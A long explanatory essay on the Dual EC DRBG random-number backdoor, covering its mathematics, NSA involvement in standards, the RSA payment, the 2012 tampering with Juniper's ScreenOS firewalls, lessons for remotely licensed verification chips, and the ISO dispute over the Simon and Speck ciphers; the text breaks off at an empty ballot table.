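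When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first send each other random numbers from their generators, which anyone on the line can read. The same generators then supply the secret numbers that the two sides use to work out their encryption key. An eavesdropper who could work out a generator's internal state from a public number would know the key and could read the connection without attacking the cipher. A sound generator prevents this by computing its outputs with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse.

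### Two points and a secret number

Dual EC's one-way function is based on elliptic curves. The points on the curves it uses are pairs of whole numbers x and y for which y^2 and x^3 + ax + b, with a and b fixed, leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, so adding s copies of a point P gives another point, written sP. A computer can calculate sP from s and P almost instantly, but no known method recovers s from P and sP in a reasonable time.

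The standard prints two points, P and Q, which are the same for every user. If the current state is s, the generator computes:

- the output, which is the x-coordinate of sQ without its top 16 bits
- the next state, which is the x-coordinate of sP

In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out in the slides *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* that someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can predict the generator's output. That person can multiply an observed sQ by d to get sP, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so a single output is enough to compute all the later ones.

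The same trick works with the whole numbers from 1 to 22 in place of the points, which makes it easy to check by hand. Raising a number to the power s and keeping the remainder after division by 23 replaces adding a point to itself s times. If Q = 5 and the secret d = 3, then P is the remainder of 5^3 = 125, which is 10. The standard would print Q = 5 and P = 10.

A user's generator starts in the secret state 7. It outputs 17, the remainder when 5^7 = 78,125 is divided by 23, and moves to state 14, the remainder when 10^7 is divided by 23. The eavesdropper sees only the 17 but knows that d is 3, so they compute 17^3 = 4,913, which also leaves a remainder of 14. This is the generator's new state, so they can calculate the next output, 13 (the remainder of 5^14), before the user's computer produces it.

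| Secret state | Public output (5^state) | Next state (10^state) | Eavesdropper's result (output^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

The last two columns always agree, because (5^s)^3 = (5^3)^s = 10^s.

In the real standard, P was the curve's usual base point and only Q was new, but a designer can still build the back door by choosing Q. *The basic back door*, a page on Project Bullrun, a website that several cryptographers run about Dual EC, gives the method. In the small example, a designer who has to accept P = 10 picks the secret number 15 and publishes Q = 10^15, which leaves 5 on division by 23. Powers modulo 23 repeat after 22 steps, and 3 × 15 = 45 leaves 1 on division by 22, so Q^3 = P and the designer has d = 3. On the real curve, a computer does this calculation immediately.

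An outsider can find the small d by trying at most 22 exponents. The smallest curve in the standard has nearly 2^256 points, and the best known methods need about 2^128 steps to find d on it. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take around ten trillion years. Whoever made Q from a secret number can skip this search, because they can get d from that number.

The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but this adds little work for the eavesdropper. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and discard about half because no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. They then multiply the point for each remaining candidate by d, use the result to predict the next output, and keep the candidate whose prediction matches. Shumow and Ferguson tested this on the real curve, using a Q they had generated themselves so that they knew d. In every experiment,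 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

### The attack on real connections

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe tests that they and seven colleagues ran on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They did not have the real d, so they replaced the published points in four software libraries with points of their own. A TLS connection typically publishes 28 random bytes in a row, two fewer than a full block of Dual EC output, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits instead of 16.

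The researchers' cluster of 16 processors needed at most 64 minutes to recover the generator's state from the Java version of BSAFE, a library sold by the American company RSA Security, and about three hours in the worst case for Microsoft's library. The C version of BSAFE took 2.4 seconds, because it saved unused bytes from one request for the next, which let the attacker piece together a full block. With about 1,000 processors, most of the attacks would finish within a minute. The attacks also work on traffic recorded long before. In the government-validated version of OpenSSL, Dual EC did not run because its self-test failed every time. The library had passed official validation anyway, and apparently nobody had ever tried to use the generator.

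In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for a TLS option called Extended Random, which would make each side send more random bytes unencrypted. The Defense Department paid for the work and justified the option by "cryptographic parity", which the proposal does not define. Bernstein and colleagues could find no security benefit. For someone who held d, the option would cut the work of an attack from about 2^31 steps to about 2^15. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE offered the option.

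These results matter for verification chips because the chips sign their reports. Common signature methods use a fresh secret random number for each signature, and anyone who learns one such number can compute the private key. If a chip's generator had a hidden d, and the chip also publicly revealed some of its random numbers, whoever held d could sign false reports as the chip. If the US held d for an American chip in a Chinese data centre, it could fabricate evidence that China had broken the agreement.

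### How Dual EC entered three standards

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST's Kelsey (2015) confirmed that the NSA had provided Dual EC. Dual EC was added in 2003 to the draft of X9.82, a random number generation standard that an ANSI-accredited committee had been writing since 1998.

ISO was drafting its own standard at the time, without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. It had drawn more than 150 comments, most of them small corrections. The American delegation objected that the whole document was underdeveloped and attached a 153-page replacement. This was an early version of X9.82, which the Americans admitted was also unfinished, and it contained Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO accepted it as the basis for further work and in 2005 issued ISO 18031 with Dual EC included. Bernstein and colleagues presume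 that the NSA was referring to this when it called its effort "a challenge in finesse" in a classified memo. ISO's members are the standards institutes of more than 160 countries, so the generator now appeared to have international approval.

Outsiders had few chances to examine Dual EC. ANSI and ISO sell their standards at prices that discourage casual review, though NIST got permission to post the June 2004 draft of X9.82 for a workshop that July. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC there. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Johnson justified this by the "increased assurance" of tying its security to a well-studied hard problem, but that did not protect users against whoever had chosen Q.

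That October Kelsey asked Johnson by email where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, meaning that someone had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it. He added that there was another way to produce Q, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public. The alternative was a known technique in which a designer publishes a seed, scrambles it with a standard function and uses the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer gets a point without learning what multiple of P it is. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why the answer mattered.

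Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the backdoor by January 2005 and applied for patents both on using it and on avoiding it. Ferguson raised the issue with the ANSI committee the same year. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with these points to pass government validation, and that other users could reasonably make their own. NIST then added an appendix on how to make new points, but advised against doing so and still required products seeking validation to use the points printed in the standard. Kelsey said in 2013 that as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever made new points.

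Certicom's patent application, which included worked examples of the attack, was published in full in July 2006, but almost nobody noticed it until December 2013. The US patent office had referred the application to the Defense Department, whose reviewers, including the NSA, saw no need to keep it secret. Brown later said he had expected publicity to make the standards bodies withdraw the default points.

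### Objections that NIST overrode

Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, wrote to NIST in March 2006 that the output of Dual EC was biased, meaning its bits were not quite evenly random. He thought the practical effect was modest, but that the flaw was unacceptable in a generator promoted for its mathematical rigour. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko at Eindhoven improved his attack, called the generator insecure and saw no reason to use it. NIST published its standard SP 800-90 in June 2006 with Dual EC unchanged.

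The obvious repair was to discard many more bits of each output. Shumow and Ferguson later suggested discarding half, which is 128 bits on the smallest curve. That would also have closed the backdoor, because an eavesdropper would have had to guess the 128 missing bits and test about 2^127 candidate points. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

In March 2007 NIST revised the standard, making the backdoor easier to use. The 2006 version let a program mix extra data, such as the time, into the state s at each request. An eavesdropper who saw only one block of output could still compute sP, but the generator altered s before multiplying, so sP was no longer the next state. Even knowing the extra data did not reveal that state. The revision made the generator update its state once more at the end of each request, before any new data came in. The updated state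 was sP again, so the eavesdropper had only to guess the extra data. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have protected them better without helping an attacker.

In their presentation that August, Shumow and Ferguson said that the generator's security depended on a number its designer might know, but stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, published in November 2007, advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He was still puzzled, because it seemed too obvious as a backdoor and was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. In *Comments on NISTIR 7977*, Lange admitted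 that she, like many colleagues, had taken the quiet that followed as a sign that the problem was over.

### The Snowden documents and the payment to RSA

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports described a programme called SIGINT Enabling (SIGINT means signals intelligence, the interception of communications). One of its stated aims was to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems", and another was to influence standards. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007.

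Cryptographers were less surprised by this than by how many products still contained Dual EC. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules implemented it, although validation does not show that anyone used it. Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE, which other companies built into their own products.

*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, a Reuters investigation (Menn, 2013), offered a partial explanation. Two sources familiar with the contract told Menn that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former RSA employees he interviewed thought the company had made a mistake. Several said government officials had misled it by presenting Dual EC as a technical advance.

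RSA (2013) replied two days later. It categorically denied having a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, and denied ever entering a contract intending to weaken its products. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another generator. It also said it had relied on NIST after the 2007 warnings. It did not say whether it had received the money, and cited a policy of never discussing customers' business. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, called the reply a "quasi-denial". The denial and Menn's report can both be true if RSA took the money without knowing what Dual EC was for.

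RSA trusted NIST's judgment, and NIST trusted the NSA's. Computerworld, summarising the Reuters article, reported that RSA's adoption of the generator had helped the NSA persuade NIST to approve it. A foreign customer could easily have counted RSA's adoption and NIST's approval as two independent endorsements.

NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the September reports. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST issued a draft without it on 21 April 2014 and the final revision on 24 June 2015.

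### What the record proves about the NSA

It is well documented that the NSA supplied the algorithm and the points and told the committee that it had generated the points in secret. Johnson's email, written when nobody had reason to invent the story, is good evidence that the NSA also blocked the use of a verifiable Q. The claim about the payment depends on Menn's two sources, and the claim about the NSA's purpose depends on the Times's account of classified memos.

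The claim that the NSA kept d, or ever used it, is an inference. Anyone who holds d could prove it by publishing the number, because a single multiplication would show that dQ = P, but nobody has done so. The NSA has no comparable way to prove that it discarded d. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem* leaves open whether the backdoor was deliberate and says that the designers' opportunity to include one is what matters for security. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the episode for NIST, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor.

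Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to use such a slow generator, and was happy for others to choose different points. This would explain the request to validate existing devices, but not why Johnson could not discuss a verifiable Q, or why the NSA would pay RSA to make the generator a default. The payment also answers Schneier's puzzle of 2007, since a generator too slow for any engineer to choose can still become widely used if it is on by default. George added that critics had never made their own points and recovered real data with them, but Bernstein and colleagues had posted a paper doing this the month before.

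The NSA declined to comment on Menn's report. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, the agency refused to cooperate with NIST's investigation into the origin of P and Q. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the agency's research director, wrote in a mathematics journal that the NSA should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a backdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". In a reply in Notices of the AMS (2015), a group of cryptographers observed that he never directly denied that a backdoor existed and accused him of misleading readers by omission.

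### NIST's review and its dealings with the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisory committee, VCAT, to examine what had gone wrong, and the committee convened seven experts. Nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting in May 2014, and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) included an individual report from each expert.

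Felten found that NIST had deferred to the NSA on both the bias and the possible backdoor, and that either problem should have been enough to exclude Dual EC. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith. The agency had no elliptic curve specialist on staff at the time. In one working draft Kelsey wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked for someone who understood the attacks. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one.

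NIST also had some reason to trust the NSA. In the 1970s the agency made unexplained changes to the internals of an earlier cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. Outside researchers later found that the changes protected it against an attack they had not known about at the time. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher obsolete sooner. The NSA's 1989 agreement with NIST arguably gave the agency a veto over standards, because a dispute could go as far as the President and NIST could not act until it was resolved. A 2010 version of the agreement dropped that procedure.

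Felten argued that every suspected NSA backdoor in NIST's standards also made users less safe from attackers other than the NSA. He therefore rejected the defence that a backdoor only the NSA could use might benefit the United States on balance. For example, Dual EC let software vendors substitute their own P and Q, so a malicious employee could install a private backdoor. An unknown party later did something similar to Juniper's firewalls.

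Suspicion spread to algorithms that nobody had shown to be weak. NIST recommends 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, including the three that Dual EC uses. The NSA generated these curves, some from seeds whose origin it never explained. If the agency knew of a rare weakness in curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Felten had no evidence of this but could not rule it out, and he urged NIST to generate new curves in public. NIST (2015) replied that it knew of no attack on the existing curves, and began to re-evaluate them.

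The same reply reported an extra $6 million for cryptographic work and promised to publish comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. Kelsey announced that NIST would list NSA co-authors as authors, some of whom had previously appeared only in the acknowledgements, and would require public analysis before considering an NSA algorithm. He said NIST would also encourage the NSA to take its designs to conferences and standards organisations, and named two ciphers, Simon and Speck, which later caused a dispute at ISO. He thought the new procedures might help but were mostly not enough to prevent another Dual EC, and he put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST.

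Under the final rules in NIST (2016), NIST must examine any constants in a proposed algorithm, which would have covered Q, and must identify any other agency whose staff designed an algorithm. But federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA and keeps the names of some NSA employees secret, and the two agencies' technical staff meet monthly. NIST promised to review the rules every five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a web page updated in August 2025, still lists the 2016 document as the governing text and describes a separate project, begun in 2021, to re-examine older publications one by one. A foreign government can therefore inspect NIST's published algorithms and constants far more easily than it could in 2006, but it still has to rely on NIST's account of what the NSA contributes in the monthly meetings.

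## Juniper's firewalls, where an unknown party changed the lock

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, told customers that someone had tampered with ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015), the company's chief information officer wrote that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker take control of a firewall and decrypt its private connections. He had no reports of anyone using it and did not explain how it worked. Within days, outside researchers compared the repaired software with the version it replaced and found that the intruder had changed the point Q in Dual EC, which ScreenOS used to generate random numbers.

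### What the firewalls did and who used them

A firewall controls which outside computers can reach the ones inside a network. NetScreen devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites, such as a head office and its branches, so that it can cross the public internet. Anyone who can decrypt a VPN connection can read everything the organisation sends over it.

According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the customers included major banks, nine of the world's top ten telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department. At an April 2016 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Cybersecurity Detection, Response, and Mitigation* (2017), the subcommittee chairman, Will Hurd, said that at least 12 federal agencies and some intelligence entities had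 received the emergency repair. Three agencies took more than 50 days to finish installing it. One was the Treasury, which had 57 affected devices, including one at the Mint.

The Treasury's chief information officer testified that, as far as the department knew, nobody had taken information. Hurd, a former CIA officer, pointed out that an attacker who can decrypt traffic in transit does not need to break in and take anything. The official answered that the four devices facing the internet did not carry VPN connections. Other customers could not easily rule out that their traffic had been read, because Juniper had warned that there was no way to detect decryption.

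### Five changes in one release

Juniper had admitted in October 2013, after the Snowden reports, that ScreenOS used Dual EC. It gave two reasons not to worry: that it had generated its own points, and that it used Dual EC only to seed a second generator, X9.31, which supplied the random numbers ScreenOS used. The first reason holds only if nobody knew the secret number d for Juniper's Q, and Juniper has never shown how it generated Q. The second should have been enough by itself, because the attack needs raw Dual EC output.

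Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, took apart dozens of ScreenOS releases from nearly a decade and found that X9.31 never ran in the normal configuration. The program first got 32 bytes of seed from Dual EC. It was then supposed to call X9.31 four times, for eight bytes each, while a counter rose from 0 to 32. From 2008 the two steps shared one counter, and the seeding step left it at 32, so the program skipped X9.31. The Dual EC bytes were still in the memory from which the rest of ScreenOS read its random numbers, so ScreenOS used them instead.

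The routine is about a dozen lines long. Several experienced researchers read it knowing that it probably contained a bug, but they missed it until Willem Pinckaers spotted it. The accredited laboratory that had tested ScreenOS for government certification had missed it too.

The bug arrived in version 6.2, in October 2008, together with Dual EC and three other changes that helped an eavesdropper. Two of those three changes involved nonces, the random numbers that each side sends unencrypted when a connection opens. In practice, an eavesdropper needs at least 26 bytes of a single output block to recover Dual EC's state, so the old 20-byte nonces were too short. The new 32-byte nonces contained a full 30-byte block plus two bytes of the next, just enough to check a guess.

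| | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 (October 2008) | Benefit to someone who knew d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of seeds | Unpredictable events in the system | Dual EC with Juniper's Q | A generator they could predict |
| New seed | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Dual EC ran each time |
| Loop counter | Separate | Shared with the seeding step | Raw Dual EC output reached the network |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Enough output to recover the state |
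| Nonce timing | On demand | In advance, usually before the keys | One recorded connection was often enough |

The attack needs every change in the table except the last. The timing of the nonces matters because an eavesdropper who recovers the state can compute later numbers but not earlier ones. ScreenOS kept a store of ready-made nonces and refilled it before generating the secret numbers behind keys. Anyone reading the code would expect the opposite order, which would protect the connection, because ScreenOS sends its half of the key exchange before its nonce. In a simple set-up, the generator's first four outputs after start-up become nonces, and the fifth and sixth become the secret numbers. The first connection then uses outputs one and five, and an eavesdropper who works out the state from output one can run the generator forward to output five.

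To check this, the researchers bought a Juniper VPN device, made their own Q so that they knew d, and installed ScreenOS with that Q in it. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection without needing packets from any other. For one of the three kinds, an eavesdropper also needs a password that the two ends share. The researchers knew theirs, though many real ones are weak enough to guess. An older, little-used option that encrypts the nonces would have stopped the attack.

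The device's output revealed almost nothing. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier version of the study by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, did find one sign that raw Dual EC output was leaking. Because of an unrelated mistake, the first and thirty-first bytes of a ScreenOS nonce were never zero. A sound generator would produce 500 nonces in a row with no zero in either position only about once in 50 attempts, so a customer who knew where to look could have detected the leak. But the same pattern appears whichever Q is in the device, so it could not have revealed that Q had been swapped.

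### Who wanted Dual EC in ScreenOS

As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Bloomberg reported that the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition for some future contracts, citing a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees who took part in the decision or heard about it from those who did. Pentagon officials visited Juniper at least once a year to go over planned upgrades with senior NetScreen engineers. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor, and some objected, but the company added the generator to please a large customer and because NIST had approved it. The Defense Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

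Juniper has confirmed part of this. Reuters reported in October 2020 that Juniper told a security researcher in 2016 that Dual EC was a "customer requirement". According to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*, Juniper also told Congress that a customer had asked for Dual EC, but would not name the customer and said that nobody involved in the decision still worked at the company.

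A Pentagon demand explains why Dual EC was in the product, but not why Juniper used a Q that it said it had generated itself. To read the traffic, the NSA needed a Q whose secret, d, it held, either the one NIST printed or another that it supplied. If Juniper generated its own Q honestly, nobody held d and the generator was useless for spying until 2012. Juniper also listed several approved algorithms in its 2009 application for US and Canadian government approval but left out Dual EC, although it had supposedly added Dual EC to qualify for government contracts.

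Some of the other changes have ordinary explanations. Dual EC was roughly 125 times slower than X9.31, which is a good reason to generate nonces in advance. The engineers had rewritten the generator to produce 32 bytes at a time, and may simply have lengthened the nonces to match, though Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. The shared counter could be a mistake or sabotage, and the code would look the same either way. Only Juniper's internal records and its engineers' memories could settle which.

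### Who replaced Q

Someone changed the source code before the releases of August and September 2012, replacing Q. The device tests its generator by running it on a fixed input and comparing the result with a stored answer. The intruder replaced that answer too, so the test still passed. Juniper's official releases contained the intruder's Q until December 2015. A second change added a hard-coded password that gave administrator access to anyone who knew it. Checkoway and colleagues trace it to a release of April 2013, while Bloomberg's sources put it in 2014.

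According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that Bloomberg reviewed, the hackers were APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. In 2012 the group stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper noticed the theft, took it for commercial espionage and played it down in reports to the FBI and the Defense Department. It did not notice that the hackers returned shortly afterwards, reached the server where the company prepared new releases, and changed Q there.

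Reuters had already reported that investigators blamed the Chinese government, also citing two unnamed people, who would not describe the evidence. Both reports may rely on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Juniper has said only that it suspects a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed all attacks and accusations without conclusive evidence, and compared the United States to a thief shouting "catch the thief".

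According to a 2011 document that Snowden leaked, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had developed secret methods for breaking into at least 13 NetScreen models, with the NSA's knowledge. Nothing published connects that work with the change to Q.

### What Juniper and the NSA have answered

Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, restored its original Q and kept Dual EC, so anyone who held d for that Q would have regained access. Three weeks later, in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products* (Worrall, 2016), the company insisted that the repair had fixed the problem but promised to replace both random number generators in the first half of 2016.

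Congress has asked about the affair several times. In January 2016 Hurd told a reporter that a House inquiry would examine whether the original alteration was made for the NSA (The Japan Times, 2016). In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, two other senators and 13 members of the House sent Juniper eight questions, which cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020) reprints. They asked who had made Juniper's Q, why the nonces had grown, and what the investigation had found.

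Juniper Networks (2020) replied on 17 July that an attacker had gained the ability to review and change the ScreenOS source code, that Juniper had followed NIST's standard, as other large companies had, and that it "does not and will not" put backdoors in its products. It added that "the intrusion was neither caused nor aided by the use of Dual_EC_DRBG". It said nothing about the origin of Q or the nonces. Reuters, describing Juniper's answers to Congress, reported that the company had never investigated why it installed Dual EC.

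In January 2021 ten members of Congress wrote to the NSA. The Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks* lists their seven questions, including whether the agency knew of a backdoor when it gave Dual EC to NIST and whether it had asked Juniper to use different points. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff in 2018, and that the agency had since told his office it could not find. The NSA declined to comment to reporters, and by September 2021 Wyden was saying it had refused to answer him.

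### The case against "nobody but us"

The NSA's term for a weakness that only its creator can use is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual EC is about as good an attempt at one as anyone has published. Any codebreaker with enough skill could exploit Crypto AG's weakened ciphers, but a stranger cannot exploit Dual EC without finding d, which is out of practical reach. The intruder at Juniper picked a new secret number, computed the matching Q and put it into the product, replacing a 32-byte constant and a test answer. As far as is known, the intruder did not find or steal the d for the old Q.

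Critics of government access to encryption had mostly worried about how to guard the secret keys. Checkoway and colleagues drew attention to another danger, that an attacker can replace the matching public key, which sits in every copy of the product. Their co-author Matthew Green, a cryptographer, had made the point within days of the announcement in *On the Juniper backdoor*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. He wrote that the attackers could "simply walk in and change the drapes" because someone else had already done the plumbing and wiring.

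The swap also made the old d useless on every firewall that took the new release. An agency that had been using it to read this traffic would have lost access one device at a time, starting in the autumn of 2012, with no fault on its own side to explain the loss. Nobody has said publicly that this happened. Perhaps nobody held the old d, or perhaps its holder worked out what had happened and kept quiet while American agencies went on using the firewalls.

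This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from the case. If Juniper generated its Q honestly, its firewalls contained the complete machinery for a backdoor before 2012, but nobody could use it until the intruder took it over. That is a weaker finding than the common account, in which the Chinese captured an NSA backdoor, but it may be more worrying, because the machinery was dangerous even when nobody controlled it.

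The NSA seems to have taken the risk seriously. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that before seeking a backdoor, the agency must now weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some kind of warning if adversaries discover and manipulate it. The warning requirement suggests that the agency has reservations about NOBUS.

### Was the real fault poor control of source code?

Juniper said that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. This implies that the lesson would be to protect source code, since an attacker who can rewrite it can plant any backdoor. Green told CyberScoop, in *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, that the statement was technically true because the hackers did not break in through Dual EC, but that it obscured what they did once inside.

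The reply has some merit. The hard-coded password was a crude backdoor that stayed in Juniper's code for at least a year and a half, and the same intruders could have used it to get into the firewalls even if ScreenOS had never contained Dual EC. A company that assumes the theft of its source code is ordinary commercial espionage, and doesn't check whether anyone changed the original, will probably ship a backdoor sooner or later.

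But the new Q was more useful to an attacker than the password. To use the password, an attacker had to log in to each firewall, which left a small record that a skilled attacker could delete. With the new Q, the attacker could sit elsewhere on the network and read recorded traffic, leaving no trace on the firewall. To get the same result from version 6.1, the intruder would have had to replace the generator, disable X9.31 and lengthen the nonces without any Juniper engineer questioning the changes. Juniper had already made those changes itself in 2008. So although poor control of source code explains how the intruder got in, a tiny edit was so useful because of the existing design.

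Better security at Juniper would probably have prevented the swap, so a defender of NOBUS could argue for building such functions only where the constant is safe. But the agency holding the secret would then have to protect both its own key and every company that stores the constant, for as long as the product is in use, and it could hardly tell those companies which number to guard without telling them why.

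### What this means for a chip with remote access

Nvidia has used a similar argument against kill switches in its chips. The comparison with Juniper works best for chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a licence signed by an inspector. To check the signature, each chip must store the inspector's public key, which is the equivalent of Q. Someone who replaced that key with their own could sign licences without stealing the inspector's private key. A host could license its own chips for any use, and a hostile third party could refuse licences and shut down data centres on both sides of an agreement. An intruder could do much less with a chip that only reports its location. At worst, they could falsify or leak its reports, which could still wreck a treaty but could not turn off any chips.

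Who can replace the key depends on where it is stored. If it is in firmware, anyone who gets into the supplier's release system can change it, and the supplier will then sign and distribute the altered version, much as Juniper distributed the intruder's Q in its official releases. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the key in the silicon, but then nobody can replace it if the secret leaks, and anyone who tampers with the design puts their own key permanently into every chip.

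The United States has as much reason to worry as the host. If Bloomberg's sources are right, a group linked to China altered an American security product inside the American company that made it, and the Defense Department was among the customers. An inspector who relied on a chip with American firmware would have to consider whether the host's hackers had already compromised the supplier, and could not tell by testing the chip's outputs.

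An openly declared function does have one protection that ScreenOS lacked. If the treaty partners published the correct key and could read the one stored in each chip, they could compare the two, and a change like the one in 2012 would show up in the first chip they checked. Juniper's customers had the software with the altered Q for three years, but they had no published value to compare it with and no reason to look. But the comparison works only if inspectors can read the stored key without relying on the chip's own software to report it, and it would not reveal a second, undeclared key elsewhere on the chip.

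## Two refusals of US-designed security technology

In 2014, nine years after ISO adopted Dual EC, the United States proposed two more NSA designs to it, the ciphers Simon and Speck. A minority of countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, blocked the proposal, although nobody had found a practical way to break either cipher. China has been refusing American security technology for longer. In 2007 it began to shut foreign companies out of its market for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip specified by a group that American companies founded, and it wrote a specification for its own chip.

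### Two ciphers for very small devices

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. The NSA designed Simon for hardware and Speck for software. Both repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, a few dozen times and mix in a different piece of the key each time. A round of Speck splits the block into halves, rotates the bits of the first half, adds the second half to it and mixes in that round's piece of the key. Then it rotates the second half and mixes in the new first half. Cheap sensors and tags can do this with very little circuitry or power.

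Neither cipher contains a constant like Dual EC's Q, so an NSA backdoor would have to rely on an attack that academic cryptographers had not discovered. Delegates could not dismiss this possibility, because the agency had made unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s.

NSA researchers began work on the Simon and Speck ciphers in 2011 and published them in summer 2013, according to the agency's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*. In autumn 2014, the United States proposed adding them to ISO's standard on lightweight block ciphers so that the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market. The standard already contained two ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, said in Menn's (2017) *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that there were "probably some legitimate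 questions" about whether anyone needed two more.

### Why delegates objected

Menn interviewed a dozen current and former delegates and read some of their emails. More than a dozen of the experts involved feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. "I don't trust the designers," said Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate and computer scientist, citing Snowden's papers. After a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, the German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were very concerned. He asked how companies could rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard only a few years earlier.

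The delegates also had technical complaints. Cryptographers expect a cipher's designer to explain the design and publish the attacks they tried. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a 2017 post on the blog of the Berlin business school ESMT, called both practically mandatory. The NSA had done neither. Without this information, outsiders have to repeat the designer's work before they can add to it. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, the cryptographers Ashur and Luykx (2018) accused the agency of refusing "constantly and systematically" to give details of its choices.

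Ashur and Luykx opposed the ciphers in the ISO discussions, and much of what is public about these closed meetings comes from their side. The opponents recall that an NSA expert at Jaipur who had also worked on Dual EC's standardisation called it the elephant in the room, and said that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. The official summary of the meeting omits the exchange. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the project's editors, so NSA staff drafted the replies to criticism of the NSA's work.

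When ISO first asked its members for views, in the spring of 2015, only four countries answered. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them. A country that never intends to use a cipher loses little by approving it, so Russia's support is probably weak evidence that it trusted the NSA.

### Three ballots and a cancellation

In a straw poll at a meeting in Tampa in April 2016, experts favored writing a second working draft over moving straight to a ballot, 16 to 8 with 8 abstentions. That October, the NSA's editors dropped the versions with 48-bit blocks and sent the rest to national standards bodies for a vote, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

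| Ballot closed | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
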